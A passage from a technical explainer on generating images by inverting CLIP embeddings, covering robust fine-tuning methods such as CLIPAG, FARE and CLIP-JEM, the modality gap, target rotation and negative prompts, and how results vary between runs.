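However, making a model more robust improves its gradients only up to a point. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes changes that keep a photograph natural, such as lengthening a dog's ears, from changes that make it less natural, such as adding static. A model that is robust mainly to static still responds to the ears, so its gradient consists largely of natural-looking changes. The paper compared gradients with an estimate of the direction that most quickly makes an image more probable as a photograph, and the match was best at an intermediate level of robustness. Weakly robust models still respond to static, while excessively robust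 ones respond too little to any change.

### CLIPAG

CLIPAG, by Ganz and Elad, was the first study of this effect in CLIP. For an image $x$ with caption $p$, the adversary lowers their similarity and the training step raises it again:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,p)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le1.5}\;\Big[1-\cos\big(V_\theta(x+\delta),\,T(p)\big)\Big]$$

The program also compares each image with the other captions in the batch, as in CLIP's original training. Otherwise, the encoder could lower the loss by giving every image the embedding of an average caption. The text encoder stays frozen, which halves the number of weights to train and gives the image encoder a stable target.

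The $L_2$ norm in the formula is the ordinary length of $\delta$, treated as a list of 150,528 numbers. Changing every colour value by one level out of 255 gives a length of about 1.5. Ganz and Elad chose such a small limit because they wanted better gradients rather than strong protection against attacks, and a larger limit might have made the encoder lose more of what it had learned. They started from an open ViT-B/32 and fine-tuned it on captioned web images from four collections.

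Ganz and Elad compared the gradients of three encoders, and the robust encoder's gradients matched the text best for both photographs and cartoons. Smoothing the ordinary encoder with noise had helped only partly. The robust gradients also showed fainter outlines of the encoder's square patches. ViT-B/32 first processes each of its 49 patches separately, so nothing at this stage makes the gradient continue smoothly across a border. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the patches. When Ganz and Elad trained a ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches, its pictures contained visible artefacts.

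The clearest numbers come from CLIPDraw, which optimises curved strokes. The table repeats the earlier results for ordinary CLIP and adds those for the robust encoder.

| Encoder guiding CLIPDraw | Augmentations | Right prompt picked by ConvNeXt | Right prompt picked by ViT-H/14 | Score for appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 2% | 1% | 3.70 |
| Robust | No | 19% | 32% | 3.98 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 31% | 70% | 4.14 |
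| Robust | Yes | 52% | 72% | 4.31 |

Without augmentations, the judging models could not identify the ordinary encoder's drawings, but they identified the robust encoder's fairly often. The ordinary encoder with augmentations still did better than the robust encoder without them. When both encoders used augmentations, robustness helped a lot according to ConvNeXt but hardly at all according to ViT-H/14. Robust training at this strength therefore reduces the need for augmentations but does not eliminate it.

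Ganz and Elad also kept the augmentations when they optimised pixels. Each search took 1,000 steps with random crops, colour changes and similar alterations, but no smoothness penalty. It started from an image of coloured blobs, which they drew from a simple statistical model of tiny photographs and chose for its similarity to the phrase. Random noise also worked as a start. The pictures for 30,000 MS-COCO captions had an FID of 42.3. They were often colourful and cartoonish, which Ganz and Elad suspect was partly due to words such as "magical" in the prompts. Making the encoder robust also didn't stop the search from writing words into pictures. One image for a caption about a fiesta contained an attempt to spell "fiesta".

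### TeCoA and FARE

Croce and colleagues used no augmentations. They compared two ways of making CLIP robust, which differ in the target embedding for an altered image.

TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training, uses class names. If $t_y$ is the text for the image's true class, such as "A photo of a lighthouse", and $t_k$ runs over the texts for all the classes, TeCoA minimises

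$$\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{\exp\cos\big(V_\theta(x+\delta),T(t_y)\big)}{\sum_k\exp\cos\big(V_\theta(x+\delta),T(t_k)\big)}$$

FARE, or fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings, uses no text at all. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $V_0$, and minimises

$$\sum_x\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|V_\theta(x+\delta)-V_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

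TeCoA trains the encoder to match an altered photograph of a lighthouse to the word "lighthouse" better than to the other class names. FARE trains it to give the altered photograph the same embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one, including whatever that embedding represents about the weather, the rocks and the style of the picture.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, developed FARE to address two problems with TeCoA. TeCoA's class names come from ImageNet, so its objective doesn't protect the image's relation to other phrases. TeCoA also depends only on an embedding's direction, so the embedding's length can drift, which matters for other systems that use it. FARE addresses both problems by keeping the whole vector fixed.

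Croce and colleagues fine-tuned with both methods on ImageNet for two passes through the data, with $\varepsilon=4/255$ in the $L_\infty$ norm. This norm measures the largest change to any single colour value, so each value may move by up to four levels out of 255. A change that uses the full allowance everywhere has an $L_2$ length of about 6.1, four times CLIPAG's limit. Other models called TeCoA may have been trained differently. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original version used a radius of 1/255 and ten passes, with two attack steps per image, and later researchers got better results with ten attack steps and two passes.

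To draw a picture from a phrase, Croce and colleagues started from mid-grey with faint random noise and ran 500 steps of projected gradient descent. They scaled the embeddings of the picture and the phrase to length 1 and minimised the squared distance between them. This distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so minimising it is equivalent to the plain objective of maximising cosine similarity. They also limited the picture's distance from the starting grey to 100 in the $L_2$ norm, an average change of roughly a quarter of the full brightness range. This limit restrains contrast but doesn't favour recognisable images over noise.

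Optimising pixels to match a phrase mainly produced noise with ordinary CLIP, but with the robust versions it produced recognisable features of the phrase, including well-known people and paintings. The starting image, search and phrase were the same, and only the encoder's weights differed, so the fine-tuning must have made the pictures readable.

Robust training probably didn't supply the subjects of the pictures. FARE's training uses no text, and TeCoA's uses only the names of ImageNet classes, so neither method teaches an encoder which face belongs to a famous name. That association almost certainly comes from CLIP's original training. The argument is weaker for a picture of a dog, because ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs and TeCoA trains on their labels.

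### CLIP-JEM

Adversarial training trains the encoder only on images close to real photographs. A pixel search starts from noise, far from any such image, and may reach an unnatural image that scores well without ever coming near a photograph. In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024), Ganz and Elad addressed this with CLIP-JEM, which also trains the encoder on the images its own searches produce.

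Each training step has two parts. The first is adversarial training on captioned photographs, much as in CLIPAG. For the second, the program starts from random pixels and runs a 50-step search for each of several captions with the current encoder. It then trains the encoder to give the real photograph a high similarity to its caption and the generated images a low one. For captions $p_k$ with real images $x_k$ and generated images $\tilde x_i$, this second loss is

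$$-\sum_k\log\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(V(x_k),T(p_k))\big)}{\sum_i\exp\big(s\cos(V(x_i),T(p_k))\big)+\sum_i\exp\big(s\cos(V(\tilde x_i),T(p_k))\big)}$$

where $s$ is a scaling factor as in CLIP's own training. The total loss is the adversarial loss plus 0.1 times this one. As training continues, the search has to find new unnatural images that score well, and the next step lowers their scores too.

Adversarial training prevents a tiny change from giving a good photograph a low score, and the second loss prevents a bad image from getting a high one. In a short test, the second loss alone produced nothing meaningful, adversarial training alone produced meaningful but unrealistic pictures, and the two together produced the most realistic pictures.

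Ganz and Elad also tested how much small adversarial changes could raise the similarity between pure noise images and a text. They allowed each colour value to change by at most 2 levels out of 255. In ordinary CLIP, the attack raised the noise's average similarity to the text from 0.20 to 0.30, as high as successful edits of real photographs scored. In CLIP-JEM, the noise's similarity rose only from 0.091 to 0.096, while the edited photographs scored 0.20. A search with CLIP-JEM therefore gains very little from making such changes to noise.

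Producing a finished picture requires only 50 steps and no augmentations. Ganz and Elad generated 30,000 pictures from MS-COCO captions with encoders of several sizes, and trained a comparable CLIPAG model on the same data. In the table, CLIPSIM is again multiplied by 100.

| Method and encoder | Weights in image encoder | Augmentations | FID | CLIPSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-L | 200 million | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
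| CLIPAG, ConvNeXt-L | 200 million | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | 88 million | No | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-B | 88 million | No | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-L | 200 million | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNeXt-XXL | 846 million | No | 23.4 | 33.5 |

The first and fifth rows give the fairest comparison, because both use ConvNeXt-L without augmentations. Training on generated images lowered the FID from 82.0 to 26.7, slightly better than the 27.5 scored by OpenAI's first DALL-E, a dedicated image generator from 2021. Larger encoders helped, but with diminishing returns. Architecture mattered more than size. ViT-B/32 and ConvNeXt-B have about the same number of weights, but their FIDs differ by 33.5 points. Ganz and Elad attribute this to the convolutional network's built-in bias towards natural images, and they again saw a grid of patches in the transformer's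 pictures.

The realism is a drawback for anyone studying CLIP. CLIP-JEM is trained directly to score real photographs above the images its search produces, so its weights contain an image prior learned from photographs. This makes its pictures as hard to attribute to CLIP as those made with a trained generator.

### From the robust copy back to the original

A picture made with a robust encoder is direct evidence about that encoder. Whether it is also evidence about the original depends on how much fine-tuning changed the encoder. Accuracy on ordinary photographs gives a first indication of that change. Schlarmann and colleagues measured that accuracy for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and for copies fine-tuned on ImageNet at a radius of 4/255.

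| Photographs to classify | Original CLIP | FARE copy | TeCoA copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 70.4% | 75.2% |
| Common objects (Caltech) | 83.3% | 84.7% | 78.4% |
| Models of car | 77.9% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| Kinds of flower | 79.2% | 58.1% | 38.4% |
| Land seen from satellites (EuroSAT) | 62.6% | 18.3% | 22.5% |
| Average of 13 collections other than ImageNet | 73.1% | 61.1% | 54.2% |

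The FARE copy is a reasonable stand-in for the original CLIP on common objects. It is clearly worse at telling similar cars or flowers apart, and it has lost most of the original's ability with satellite images, so a picture it produced for "a satellite photo of a forest" would be poor evidence about CLIP. TeCoA, which trained on ImageNet's labels, gained slightly on ImageNet but generally lost more than FARE elsewhere. In the comparison in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), FARE also keeps more accuracy than TeCoA on most of the datasets.

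Fine-tuning also changes which images the encoder treats as similar. Croce and colleagues used a test in which people had judged which of two images looked more like a third. Their ordinary ConvNeXt-B matched the human judgement in 87.2% of cases, the FARE version in 90.6% and the TeCoA version in 92.3%. This may help explain why the pictures are easier to read, but it also makes them harder to interpret, because a robust copy may hide differences between the original encoder and human perception.

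FARE has the best claim to represent the original, because its objective penalises any departure from the original embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that, for any image $x$ and text $p$,

$$\big|\cos(V_\theta(x),T(p))-\cos(V_0(x),T(p))\big|\;\le\;\min\left(\frac{2}{\|V_0(x)\|},\frac{2}{\|V_\theta(x)\|}\right)\big\|V_\theta(x)-V_0(x)\big\|$$

So if the two embeddings of an image are close together, the two encoders give it nearly the same similarity to any phrase, whether or not the phrase appeared in the fine-tuning data. The text encoder is frozen, so the target of the search stays the same. The target would change if a researcher also replaced the text encoder with a robust one, such as those that Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) trained in *Robustness in Both Domains*.

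The guarantee is useful only when the measured distance is small, though. If the original embedding has length 10 and the copy's embedding lies 1 away from it, the theorem allows the similarity to differ by up to 0.2. In the noise test above, ordinary CLIP's scores for a well-edited photograph and for static differed by only 0.1. The theorem could rule out a difference that large only if the embeddings were within 0.5 of each other.

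FARE also keeps the copy's embeddings close to the original's only for ImageNet photographs and small alterations of them, and an inverted image is neither. The search adds to this problem because it favours images that the copy scores unusually highly, and some of these will score highly because the copy differs from the original on them. A small average distance on photographs therefore doesn't show that the distance is small for the final image.

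Results with LLaVA are more encouraging. LLaVA is a language model that receives images through CLIP's encoder, and it was trained on the original encoder's embeddings. When Schlarmann and colleagues substituted the FARE copy without retraining the rest of LLaVA, its score for captioning MS-COCO images fell from 115.5 to 102.4, compared with 88.3 for the TeCoA copy. The FARE embeddings evidently still contain most of the information LLaVA uses, in the form it was trained on, at least for photographs.

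Croce and colleagues also tested unnatural images, but their targets were the embeddings of 100 photographs, not phrases. When they encoded the FARE version's reconstructions with ordinary CLIP, the average similarity to the original photographs was 0.70, compared with 0.99 for ordinary CLIP's own reconstructions, which looked like noise. The 0.70 partly confirms the match, but it is hard to judge without knowing how similar two unrelated photographs would be. With DINO, an image encoder trained without text, the similarity was 0.43 for the FARE reconstructions and 0.07 for ordinary CLIP's, so the readable pictures contain far more that an unrelated model can detect.

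Ganz and Elad used an ordinary CLIP model, ViT-H/14, to score pictures for 100 MS-COCO captions. Images from the generator VQGAN scored 33.4 when ordinary CLIP guided the search and 34.3 when CLIPAG did. Images made by optimising pixels directly with CLIPAG scored 36.8. So an ordinary CLIP model gives high scores to pictures made with a robust one, but the scoring model was a different and larger model than the encoder they had fine-tuned.

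Fine-tuning with a smaller radius reduces the loss of accuracy. FARE at 2/255 averaged 67.0% on the 13 collections, losing about half as much accuracy as at 4/255. In a short comparison of CLIPAG settings, a ViT-B/32 trained at 2/255 still produced satisfactory pictures, though with augmentations. Someone who wants to learn about the original CLIP should therefore use the weakest fine-tuning that makes the picture readable.

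An interpreter can also easily check an individual picture against the original weights. If a robust copy adds a seagull to "a lighthouse", the interpreter can encode the picture with the original CLIP, paint out the seagull and encode it again. If similarity to the phrase falls clearly, and by more than when the interpreter paints out an equally large patch of sky, that would suggest the original has the association too. This check can't detect an association that fine-tuning has erased, as it may have done for many satellite images, because there is nothing in the picture to paint out.

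## Why a text embedding is a difficult target for an image

An image matches a phrase perfectly, with a cosine similarity of 1, when their embeddings point in the same direction. In CLIP, a photograph and a fitting caption typically have a similarity of only about 0.3, and successfully edited photographs scored about the same in Ganz and Elad's noise test. An optimiser can keep raising the similarity past 0.3, and an image that scores much higher need not resemble a photograph.

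### The modality gap

Photographs score so low partly because CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this modality gap on 5,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO. They scaled every embedding to length 1 and subtracted the average text embedding from the average image embedding:

$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{V(x_i)}{\|V(x_i)\|}-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{T(t_i)}{\|T(t_i)\|}$$

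The length of $\Delta$ was 0.82, so the average cosine similarity between photographs and their captions can't exceed $1-0.82^2/2$, or about 0.66. This is because two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity $c$ have a squared distance of $2-2c$, and the average squared distance between photographs and their captions can't be smaller than $0.82^2$.

At a similarity of 0.3, the squared distance is 1.4, and the constant offset between the two regions accounts for only about half of that (0.67). The rest comes from differences that vary from pair to pair, such as details in the photograph that the caption doesn't mention.

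Liang and colleagues also found that, in CLIP, two photographs had an average similarity of 0.47 and two captions had an average of 0.51. Two unrelated photographs are thus usually more similar to each other than either is to its own caption. If these averages and the gap of 0.82 describe the same embeddings, a photograph's similarity to a randomly chosen caption is about 0.15.

CLIP's training gives it no reason to raise these figures, because the objective only compares captions with one another. The scaling factor $s$ in that objective ended up at 100. Suppose the true caption scores 0.30 and each of the other 32,767 in the batch scores 0.15. The probability of the true caption is then

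$$\frac{1}{1+32{,}767\,e^{-15}}\approx0.99$$

Scores of 0.90 and 0.75 would give exactly the same probability.

Part of the gap exists before training starts. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and that each random initialisation gives a different cone. Two encoders therefore produce separate groups of embeddings even if they receive the same data. Training then keeps these groups apart. When the researchers aligned the text embeddings with the image embeddings before training a CLIP model from scratch, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75, compared with a final gap of 1.30 in a model that started with the usual separation.

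Fine-tuning CLIP with a scaling factor of 10 or less greatly reduced or closed the gap. In a small simulation with a large factor, separating image embeddings from text embeddings lowered the loss only when some images lay closer to another image's caption than to their own. Ambiguous or badly captioned images may therefore contribute to the gap.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an ideal case without separate starting cones and other suspected causes. A gap still appeared, so the paper attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training and an imbalance between the information in images and in captions. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026)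 still describes the gap as often pronounced in models of this type.

The imbalance of information between text and images is a problem for inversion, whatever its role in the gap. The phrase "a lighthouse by the sea" doesn't specify the weather, the time of day or the camera angle, but any picture of a lighthouse has to show a particular choice of each.

### Higher similarity than a photograph's

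These averages suggest that a search could score well without drawing anything in particular. If an image's embedding pointed to the middle of the text region, its average similarity to captions would equal the length of the average text embedding, about $\sqrt{0.51}$, or 0.71. That is more than twice the typical similarity between a photograph and its own caption. There may be no such image, but moving an embedding even part of the way there would raise its similarity to the phrase without adding relevant content to the image.

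In the comparison on MS-COCO captions, the images of Kazemi and colleagues had a CLIPSIM of 61.4, which is a cosine similarity of 0.614. This is about twice the usual value for a photograph, and some of the excess may be similarity to text in general. A more informative measure would subtract an image's average similarity to unrelated phrases from its similarity to its own phrase.

A check by Kazemi and colleagues also supports this. From a list of 11,913 words, they found the 20 closest to the phrase "A beautiful landscape", which included "scenic", "nature" and "mountains". They then found the 20 closest to the inverted image. The two lists shared no words, and none in the second related to landscapes. Optimising the pixels had raised the image's similarity to the phrase without placing it among the phrase's neighbours. This is a single example, and single words may be a poor guide to an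 image's embedding.

Experiments that optimise vectors inside the encoder show the drift more clearly. In *Cross the Gap*, Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025) searched from text to image and from image to text. They measured the image-to-text direction in most detail, using photographs of cars as targets and adjusting four invented words fed to the text encoder.

After 17 steps, the text embeddings were about as similar to image embeddings as those of ordinary texts are, and they worked best for finding photographs of the same model of car. After 1,000 steps, they were as similar to image embeddings as image embeddings are to each other, so the text encoder's output had drifted into the image region. Most of the advantage in finding photographs was gone. Mistretta and colleagues report the same pattern for searches from text to image. They limited the drift by optimising only one to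 four vectors, which the encoder receives in place of image patches.

*Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion* (Dell'Erba and Bagdanov, 2025) removed that limit and examined the resulting pictures. It used a large open CLIP model to search for an image embedding that matched a phrase, then passed the embedding to Kandinsky 2.2, a trained decoder that draws a picture from it. After 1,000 steps, the embedding's similarity to the phrase was about 0.63 with one adjustable vector, 0.84 with three, 0.93 with six and 0.96 with nine.

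With six or more vectors, the pictures looked much like those the decoder produced from the phrase's embedding directly. They matched the phrase but were less realistic than pictures made with ECLIPSE, a network trained to convert text embeddings into image embeddings. The next table adds two versions of the search that also move the embedding closer to those of real photographs. The benchmark mostly measures whether pictures have the right objects, colours, shapes and positions.

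| Embedding given to the decoder | Similarity to the phrase | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| The phrase's own embedding | 1 | 0.457 |
| Search with six vectors | 0.93 | 0.450 |
| Search with a pull towards the closest photograph | 0.88 | 0.415 |
| Search with a pull towards photographs in general | 0.80 | 0.389 |
| ECLIPSE | 0.65 | 0.410 |

Both pulls made the pictures look better and lowered the benchmark score. The phrase's embedding evidently encodes the right objects and attributes, at least for a decoder that can fill in the rest. It is a difficult target because it doesn't specify a complete, natural image.

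A search over pixels has at least as much freedom to leave the region of embedding space that images occupy as a direct search over patch vectors. ViT-B/32 uses a linear map to convert each square of 32 by 32 pixels from 3,072 numbers into a vector of 768. Apart from the limits on pixel values, some square of pixels can therefore produce almost any vector that a direct search might find. Augmentations and image priors restrict this freedom, but they act on the picture and do not change the target text embedding.

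### Rotating the target and blending in real images

Mistretta and colleagues closed the gap inside CLIP by fine-tuning ViT-B/32 with a scaling factor of 1 instead of the usual 100. But the model's average score for finding related images was then 27.0, compared with 39.3 after the same fine-tuning at 100. A picture from the altered model would also be weaker evidence about the original. Studies of inversion have therefore tended to leave the encoders alone and change the target.

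CLIP⁻¹, the coordinate-network method of D'Orazio and colleagues, rotates the phrase's embedding towards the image region:

1. Search a collection of captioned web images for the 256 captions closest to the phrase.
2. Collect the embeddings of these captions as the columns of a matrix $E_T$, and those of their images as the columns of $E_I$.
3. Find the matrix $R$ that best maps the captions onto their images without changing any lengths or angles.
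4. Use $R\,T(p)$ as the target in place of $T(p)$.

Step 3 is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

$$\min_R\;\|RE_T-E_I\|_F\quad\text{subject to}\quad R^\top R=I$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The problem has the exact solution $R=UW^\top$, where $U$ and $W$ are the orthogonal matrices in the singular value decomposition $E_IE_T^\top=U\Sigma W^\top$ and $\Sigma$ is diagonal.

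Suppose that, in two dimensions, two nearby captions point at 0 and 20 degrees, and their images at 70 and 80 degrees. Turning the captions to match their images would take rotations of 70 and 60 degrees, so the best single rotation is 65 degrees. A phrase at 10 degrees gets a target at 75 degrees. An image that matches this target perfectly has a similarity of only $\cos 65^\circ$, or 0.42, to the original phrase. Rotating the target should therefore lower CLIPSIM even when the search works as intended.

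The rotation is less certain for unusual phrases. ViT-B/32's embeddings have 512 coordinates, and 256 pairs determine $R$ only within the span of their caption embeddings. If part of a phrase's embedding lies outside that span, $R$ can send that part in an arbitrary direction. A phrase such as "Floating castle held by balloons in the sky" may have few close captions, so more of its embedding may lie outside the span.

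CLIP⁻¹ then blends in real images. It retrieves the eight image embeddings most similar to the phrase and averages them, giving more weight to closer matches. If $b$ is this average and $\bar e$ the average embedding of the augmented copies, all scaled to length 1 like the target, the search minimises

$$\big(1-\bar e\cdot R\,T(p)\big)+0.5\,\big(1-\bar e\cdot b\big)$$

This is equivalent to maximising $\bar e\cdot\big(R\,T(p)+0.5\,b\big)$, so the two terms form a single target in which the real images have half the weight of the rotated phrase.

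D'Orazio and colleagues tested the two corrections on 1,000 captions:

| Version of CLIP⁻¹ | FID | CLIPSIM | IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 107.1 | 38.8 | 7.7 |
| Without rotating the target | 111.3 | 46.4 | 9.1 |
| Without blending in real images | 119.7 | 49.5 | 7.9 |

Removing either correction raised the similarity to the caption and worsened FID. According to the paper, the pictures without rotation were busier and sometimes contained duplicated elements, and those without blending had harsher colours. One would expect this if the raw phrase pulls the search out of the image region. The IS results fit this explanation less well, because IS improved slightly without blending and considerably without rotation.

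There is also some doubt about what the last two rows measure. The paper's text describes each version as lacking one correction, but its table labels both as also lacking the low-to-high order of adjustment. If the labels are right, the proper baseline is the version that lacks only that order. Its CLIPSIM was 30.5 and its FID was 185.1, so removing either correction would still have raised CLIPSIM but improved FID. The effect on similarity is therefore much better supported than the effect on realism.

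Both corrections weaken the claim that the picture shows the phrase's own embedding. Rotation moves the target to roughly where CLIP places images whose captions resemble the phrase. If most lighthouse photographs in the collection include a sunset, the rotated target may favour sunsets even if the phrase's embedding does not. Blending affects the target more directly, because whatever the eight retrieved images share becomes part of it.

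A strong enough pull can replace the phrase altogether. Dell'Erba and Bagdanov pulled their search towards photographs in general by penalising the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an embedding $e$ lies from the average photograph relative to how much photographs vary in each direction:

$$\sqrt{(e-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(e-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $S$ the covariance of MS-COCO image embeddings. A weight of 0.009 improved the pictures. At 0.05 or more, the decoder drew a generic room for every phrase, probably because the embedding had moved close to $\mu$. Pulling too strongly towards the closest photograph overrode the meaning of the phrase.

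### Using an image's embedding as the target

If the target is the embedding of an existing image, the search does not have to cross the gap, and at least one image matches the target perfectly. Croce and colleagues used their robust encoders for both kinds of search and got more realistic pictures from image embeddings than from phrases. The reconstructions from image embeddings recovered subjects, colours and layout, and sometimes small details such as lettering. Different random starts mostly produced slightly shifted or mirrored versions of the same picture.

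Croce and colleagues hypothesise that the modality gap makes phrases harder to invert than photographs, and they judged the difference in realism by eye. Missing information could also explain the difference, because a photograph's embedding contains details about layout and lighting that a short phrase doesn't specify. A fairer test would compare the results of inverting photographs with those of inverting long, detailed captions of the same photographs, or add a constant offset to the text embeddings to see how much of the difference disappears.

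Even an image embedding leaves much of the image undetermined. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (2024) used diffusion models as priors to reconstruct 100 ImageNet pictures from their ViT-B/32 embeddings. The average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 13.2 decibels, or a typical pixel error of about 22% of the full brightness range. Structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images, was 0.50. An object that is slightly out of place lowers both scores, so they may understate how recognisable the pictures are.

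Similarity between two images is also less reliable in CLIP than it might seem, because training never compares images with each other. Mistretta and colleagues converted each photograph's embedding into a text-like one before using it to find related photographs. For OpenAI's ViT-B/32, this raised the average score across 15 datasets from 39.2 to 41.2, although the conversion added no information. When they classified photographs by comparing the converted embeddings with captions, average accuracy fell from 61.9% to 56.4%. CLIP's similarities are evidently more meaningful between an image and a text than between two embeddings of the same kind.

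*IsoCLIP* traces this to the last step of each encoder, which multiplies an internal vector by a matrix to place it in the shared space. If $f$ and $g$ are the internal vectors of an image and a text, and $W_i$ and $W_t$ the two matrices, the top of the cosine formula is

$$f^\top W_i^\top W_t\,g=\sum_j\sigma_j\,(u_j\cdot f)(w_j\cdot g)$$

Each term pairs an image direction $u_j$ with a text direction $w_j$, and $\sigma_j$ is the strength of the pairing. The strengths are nearly equal over a broad middle range but vary sharply among roughly the first and last 50 pairs. In image-to-image and text-to-text search tests, the middle directions separated related items from unrelated ones far better than those at either end. *IsoCLIP* concludes that the strongest directions are mainly specific to text and the weakest mainly specific to images.

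Another possible correction, then, is to compute the similarity from the middle directions only. A search could then no longer raise its score through directions that carry little information about content. *IsoCLIP* did not test this on inverted images. The picture would also show only the part of the phrase's embedding that lies in the middle directions.

Keeping an image's embedding among those of real images doesn't make its pixels natural. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* found that the CLIP embeddings of paintings by people and by AI separate along the main directions in which they vary. The study then optimised the pixels of AI-generated paintings to move their embeddings along the most important of these directions. It limited each pixel value's change to less than 5% of the full range and penalised total variation in the change.

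The embeddings of the four paintings with published measurements moved by 0.21 to 0.47, but the paintings looked almost unchanged. By comparison, the modality gap that Liang and colleagues measured was 0.82, though in a different CLIP model. Pixel structure that people can hardly see therefore has a large effect on the embedding, even within the image region. Using an image embedding as the target removes one reason for unnatural pictures, but the search still needs an image prior or a robust encoder.

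A picture made from a photograph's embedding shows what CLIP retains of that photograph. It can be used to study a phrase only if the phrase determined which photograph to use, and even then its content comes partly from the collection that supplied the photograph.

### Written words and negative prompts

An image can also match a phrase by showing it as written text. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found multimodal neurons in CLIP, which Kazemi and colleagues describe as responding to the same concept in photographs, drawings and images of its name. This helps explain why misleading written labels, known as typographic attacks, can fool CLIP.

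Writing words in the image is probably an easy way for the search to raise the score. A few bold strokes can spell "volcano", whereas a recognisable eruption needs smoke, lava and a mountain in the right arrangement. Large letters also remain readable after small shifts and changes of colour, so augmentations don't remove them. Written words are a valid solution to the objective because web images often contain words from their captions.

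The phrase "Optical Character Recognition", which Fort and Whitaker subtracted to keep writing out of their pictures, is a negative prompt: the search tries to lower the image's similarity to it. They usually gave it a weight of −0.3, but used −0.6 for pictures of an Icelandic volcano and of Cambridge on a winter night. In general, a search can combine any number of phrases $p_k$ with weights $w_k$. If $\hat e$ and $\hat t_k$ are the embeddings of the image and the phrases, scaled to length 1, then

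$$\sum_k w_k\cos\big(V(x),T(p_k)\big)=\hat e\cdot\sum_k w_k\hat t_k$$

As with blending, the phrase and the negative prompt act as a single target. If the two have a similarity of 0.5, close to the average for two captions, a weight of −0.3 on the negative prompt barely changes the target's direction, leaving it with a similarity of 0.96 to the original phrase. A weight of −0.6 changes the direction substantially and lowers the similarity to 0.80.

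Subtracting any phrase also removes some of what all text embeddings have in common. With the same averages, the similarity between the target and the middle of the text region falls from 0.71 to about 0.56 at a weight of −0.3, and to about 0.33 at −0.6. A negative prompt could therefore improve a picture partly by moving the target out of the text region, whatever the prompt means. However, Frans and colleagues found no negative phrase that reliably improved CLIPDraw's drawings. Repeating a search with an unrelated negative prompt, such as "a wooden chair", would help separate this effect from the effect of the prompt's meaning. Fort and Whitaker don't report such a test, or how often words appear without the correction.

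A negative prompt against writing can also remove lettering that belongs in the picture. Fort and Whitaker used one when they generated national flags, including Brazil's, which has a motto across the middle. If that flag comes out without its motto, the omission is not evidence that CLIP has failed to learn the motto. Testing whether CLIP associates a phrase mainly with the printed words of the phrase itself requires running the search without the negative prompt.

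## How results vary between runs and between models

Repeating a search for the same phrase usually gives a different picture, even when every picture is readable, because the starting image and the augmentations at each step are random. The image prior and the encoder also affect the result, but they stay the same between runs unless a researcher changes them.

A program can separate the two sources of randomness by using one seed for the starting image and another for the augmentations. A researcher could then run every combination of five starting images and five augmentation sequences to see whether the pictures vary more with the starting image or with the augmentations. Averaging the gradient over more augmented copies of the image weakens the effect of the augmentations, because the random part of the gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of copies. With 32 copies, it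 is about 5.7 times smaller than with one.

### Repeated runs

D'Orazio and colleagues ran CLIP⁻¹ and Direct Ascent Synthesis several times on one phrase and measured the variance of each pixel's value between runs. The second row of the table gives this variance as a typical deviation, assuming pixel values between 0 and 1.

| | CLIP⁻¹ | Direct Ascent Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel variance between runs | 0.0447 | 0.0060 |
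| Typical deviation, share of brightness range | 21% | 8% |
| Similarity to the phrase, mean and spread | 0.315 ± 0.006 | 0.303 ± 0.008 |

The images from CLIP⁻¹ varied over seven times as much, yet they matched the phrase about equally well. Their variance in each colour channel was close to that of natural images, which suggests two runs differ at a given pixel about as much as two unrelated photographs do. D'Orazio and colleagues attribute the variety to the random weights the coordinate network can start from. They don't give the phrase or the number of runs, so the figures may not hold for other phrases.

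Pixel variance is a crude measure of how much runs differ. Moving a lighthouse 20 pixels to the left changes many pixel values but not the content, and low-contrast pictures have a low variance even if they show different scenes. Fort and Whitaker show four pictures each for a volcanic eruption in Iceland and for Cambridge on a winter night. The four volcano pictures have a similar plume and setting but differ in lighting, viewpoint and details. With only four runs, though, a feature that appears in all of them could still occur in as few as 47% of runs overall, at the 95% confidence level.

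Layout and palette are likely to vary more than the subject between runs of CLIP⁻¹, because both largely followed the starting image when D'Orazio and colleagues deliberately used a wrong one. Even then, the colours remained plausible for the objects.

With a robust encoder, Croce and colleagues found that runs differed mainly by small shifts and mirror flips. The only randomness in that search came from faint starting noise, which put the image at a distance of about 7 from plain grey, whereas the search could move up to 100. The search also targeted a photograph's embedding, so searches for phrases would probably vary more.

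### What a difference between runs can mean

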